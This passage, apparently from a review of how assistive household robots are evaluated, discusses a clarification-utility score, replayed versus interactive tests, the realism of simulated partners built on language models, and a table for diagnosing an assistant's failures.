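Suppose one assistant helps correctly in 80 of 100 steps and asks 25 questions. Its score is 0.80 ÷ 1.25 = 0.64. Another asks no questions and helps correctly in 65 of 100 steps, so it scores slightly higher, at 0.65. In effect, each question counts as an extra step in which nothing useful happened.

To match the assistant that never asks, the assistant that asks would have to be right in 81.25 steps, 16.25 more than the other. Each of its 25 questions must therefore produce 0.65 more correct steps, a number equal to the accuracy of the assistant that never asks. If that accuracy were 90%, each question would have to produce 0.9 more correct steps, and if it were 20%, only 0.2, although a question interrupts the partner equally in both cases.

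The consequences of their errors determine whether the assistant that scores 0.65 is better than the one that scores 0.64. The table compares them over 100 steps, with each question taking three of the partner's steps. The values for the napkin and the soup are made up.

| Kind of help | Saved when right | Wasted when wrong | Total for the assistant that asks | Total for the one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
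| Fetching a napkin | 2 | 1 | 65 | **95** |
| Putting plates on a table | 10 | 8 | **565** | 370 |
| Moving a pan of hot soup | 10 | 100 | **−1,275** | −2,850 |

Clarification Utility ranks the better assistant higher only for the napkin. For the plates, its ranking would be right only if a question took more than 10.8 steps. For the soup, asking is much better than not asking, but both assistants do more harm than good and should leave the pan alone. The score can't show this because it doesn't include a value for doing nothing.

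He et al. acknowledge that the score penalizes every question equally. It also penalizes every error equally, which matters more in a home. The score is reasonable for comparing assistants on one kind of task where errors are mild. Otherwise, net steps saved is the better measure, reported alongside accuracy and the number of questions.

### Replaying a record or responding to the robot

Many tests of robots that anticipate routines replay a recording of someone's day and check whether the robot predicts their next actions. Patel and Chernova argue that this overstates how well such robots work, because the person in the recording can't react. In their own test, robot and partner affect each other. They measure the robot's value as

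(change in the value of what gets done) − (change in the effort it takes)

compared with the same days without the robot.

SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 on replayed days to 0.216 with a simulated partner controlled by a language model. STREAK's score fell from 0.677 to 0.002.

Each misplaced object makes the next error more likely. Patel and Chernova prove a bound for a simple version of this problem. If a robot errs in 20% of its steps at first and each error adds five percentage points to that rate, it will be wrong at every step after 16 errors. Their formula gives at least a 95% chance that it reaches that point by step 157. This is a worst case, because the calculation assumes that the robot never recovers.

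The other reason is that good help changes what people want to do. Someone who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns in a hurry may decide to make an omelette if the robot takes over the toast and hash browns. A robot tuned to recordings of the usual breakfast will still prepare for scrambled eggs.

The type of simulated partner also affected the ranking. Patel and Chernova compared the language-model partner with a scripted one that picks things up from wherever the robot left them and continues as planned. The table shows net actions saved.

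| Robot | Scripted partner | Language-model partner |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| Oracle | 51.3% | 44.4% |

GAP came first among the realistic robots in both tests, but SLaTe-PRO moved from last place to second. The scripted partner never puts anything back, so STREAK's mistakes didn't reduce its net savings in that test. They appeared instead in how often the partner had to collect objects from unexpected places, which was in 48.3% of its actions.

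Even the more responsive partner can't adopt a new goal such as the omelette, though it can start a recorded one early, and every action counts as equally tiring. The language model behind it is the small GPT-4o mini, and no real person has used GAP.

### What simulated partners leave out

A planning program simulates annoyance, learning to keep out of the robot's way, or a change of mind only if someone programs it to. A language model can produce complaints and second thoughts, but it tends to be too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 language-model simulators with people. The best scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulated customers gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and responded to the agent's mistakes by trying something else instead of objecting. As a result, the agent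 succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Both studies are about customer service, but a household partner who never objects would distort a test even more, because an assistant learns from objections that it has the wrong goal.

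*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison for the home. Its ten simulated people also appear in tests by He and colleagues.

To compare simulated people with real ones, Ma and colleagues asked six participants to describe their personalities and record their intentions for five days. The language model then wrote five days of intentions for a simulated person with each participant's traits. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the real and simulated texts scored 0.810. The score was 0.554 when the model had no profile and 0.523 when the researchers paired participants with someone else's simulation. In a separate study, 25 people matched simulated days to personality descriptions with 71.2% accuracy.

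The robot's success score on the last day was between 0.34 and 0.51 with simulated people, depending on whether the person and home changed from day to day. It did about equally well with recorded routines and with six people who took part live, where its scores differed from these by no more than 0.022.

These checks support the simulated routines but not the simulated reactions:

- The researchers removed the clock times and merged each person's intentions into one paragraph, so the similarity score is weak evidence that activities happen at the right hour.
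- The live participants typed their choices in a short session. Ma and colleagues found that they mostly recalled a typical week, which made them more predictable than people living through a real day.
- Nobody had a robot in their way. At the end of each day, the simulated person approves any help that suits one of their tasks, under an instruction that "sequence does not matter". Plates that arrive after dinner would pass.

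### Do the rankings hold with real people?

Large differences between assistants usually remain when people replace simulated partners. The assistants in the NOPA study ranked in the same order whether they worked with people or with a planner. In *Habitat 3.0*, 30 people worked with the two robots described earlier. The robots kept the same order in relative efficiency, at 134% and 123%, though the difference in steps wasn't statistically significant.

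With simulated partners, the two robots in *Habitat 3.0* completed 51% and 72% of tasks, a difference that would have ruled out the first robot. With people, both completed every task, because people worked out what the robot was doing and moved aside or changed their plans. The simulated partners couldn't adapt in this way, so testing with them underestimated how reliable the first robot would be with people.

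Simulated tests are least trustworthy when they compare assistants of similar quality. In *PARTNR*, the two robots were nearly tied with a simulated partner, at 3,295 and 3,229 steps, and the large model completed slightly more tasks (73% compared with 70%). With human partners, the small model needed 19% fewer steps, and success was about equal. The small model responds 8.6 times as fast, which probably makes more difference when a person is waiting. The simulation did correctly predict that both robots would slow their partners down. *GAUGE* found similarly that simulated tests ranked conversational agents well overall but were unreliable for candidates of nearly equal quality, which is the comparison a developer usually has to make before releasing a new version.

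People also make mistakes that a designer didn't think to simulate. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), ten people each worked with three robots. When someone made a mistake and had to go back to the toolbox, the robot that had planned for one expected behaviour got stuck in a loop, while the two that had planned for a wider range of human actions recovered. All three earned lower rewards with people than with synthetic partners.

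### From symptom to cause

The same visible failure can have several causes. Plates on the wrong table may mean that the assistant misjudged the goal, or that it judged the goal well but took too big a risk. The logged beliefs and values usually show which mistake it made.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gave the wrong table a probability of 0.95 | Bad belief | See how often goals rated near 0.95 are correct, then rerun with the true goal |
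| The partner keeps undoing the same action, and the assistant repeats it | Bad belief: it ignores corrections, or the true goal isn't on its list | See whether the belief changes after each correction |
| The probabilities are accurate, but occasional mistakes take a long time to repair | Wrong costs: the loss from unwanted help is too low | Replace the assumed loss with repair steps from the log |
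| The assistant stands idle although every likely goal needs a plate | Wrong costs: the loss from unwanted help is too high, or its own effort counts too much | Recalculate the value of handing over a plate |
| The right plates arrive after the partner has fetched their own | Poor timing: it waited too long or responded too slowly | Find the step at which the belief stopped changing |
| The assistant turns round halfway across the room | Poor timing: it acted too soon | Rerun the episode with one more look before it acts |
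| The partner loses count of the spoonfuls when the assistant speaks | Poor timing of a useful question | Ask the same question at the partner's next pause |
| The assistant does the same thing whatever the answer | Poor question | Compare its plans before and after each possible answer |
| The partner replies "Dinner", and the assistant has to ask again | Poor question: wrong level of detail | Ask where the plates should go |
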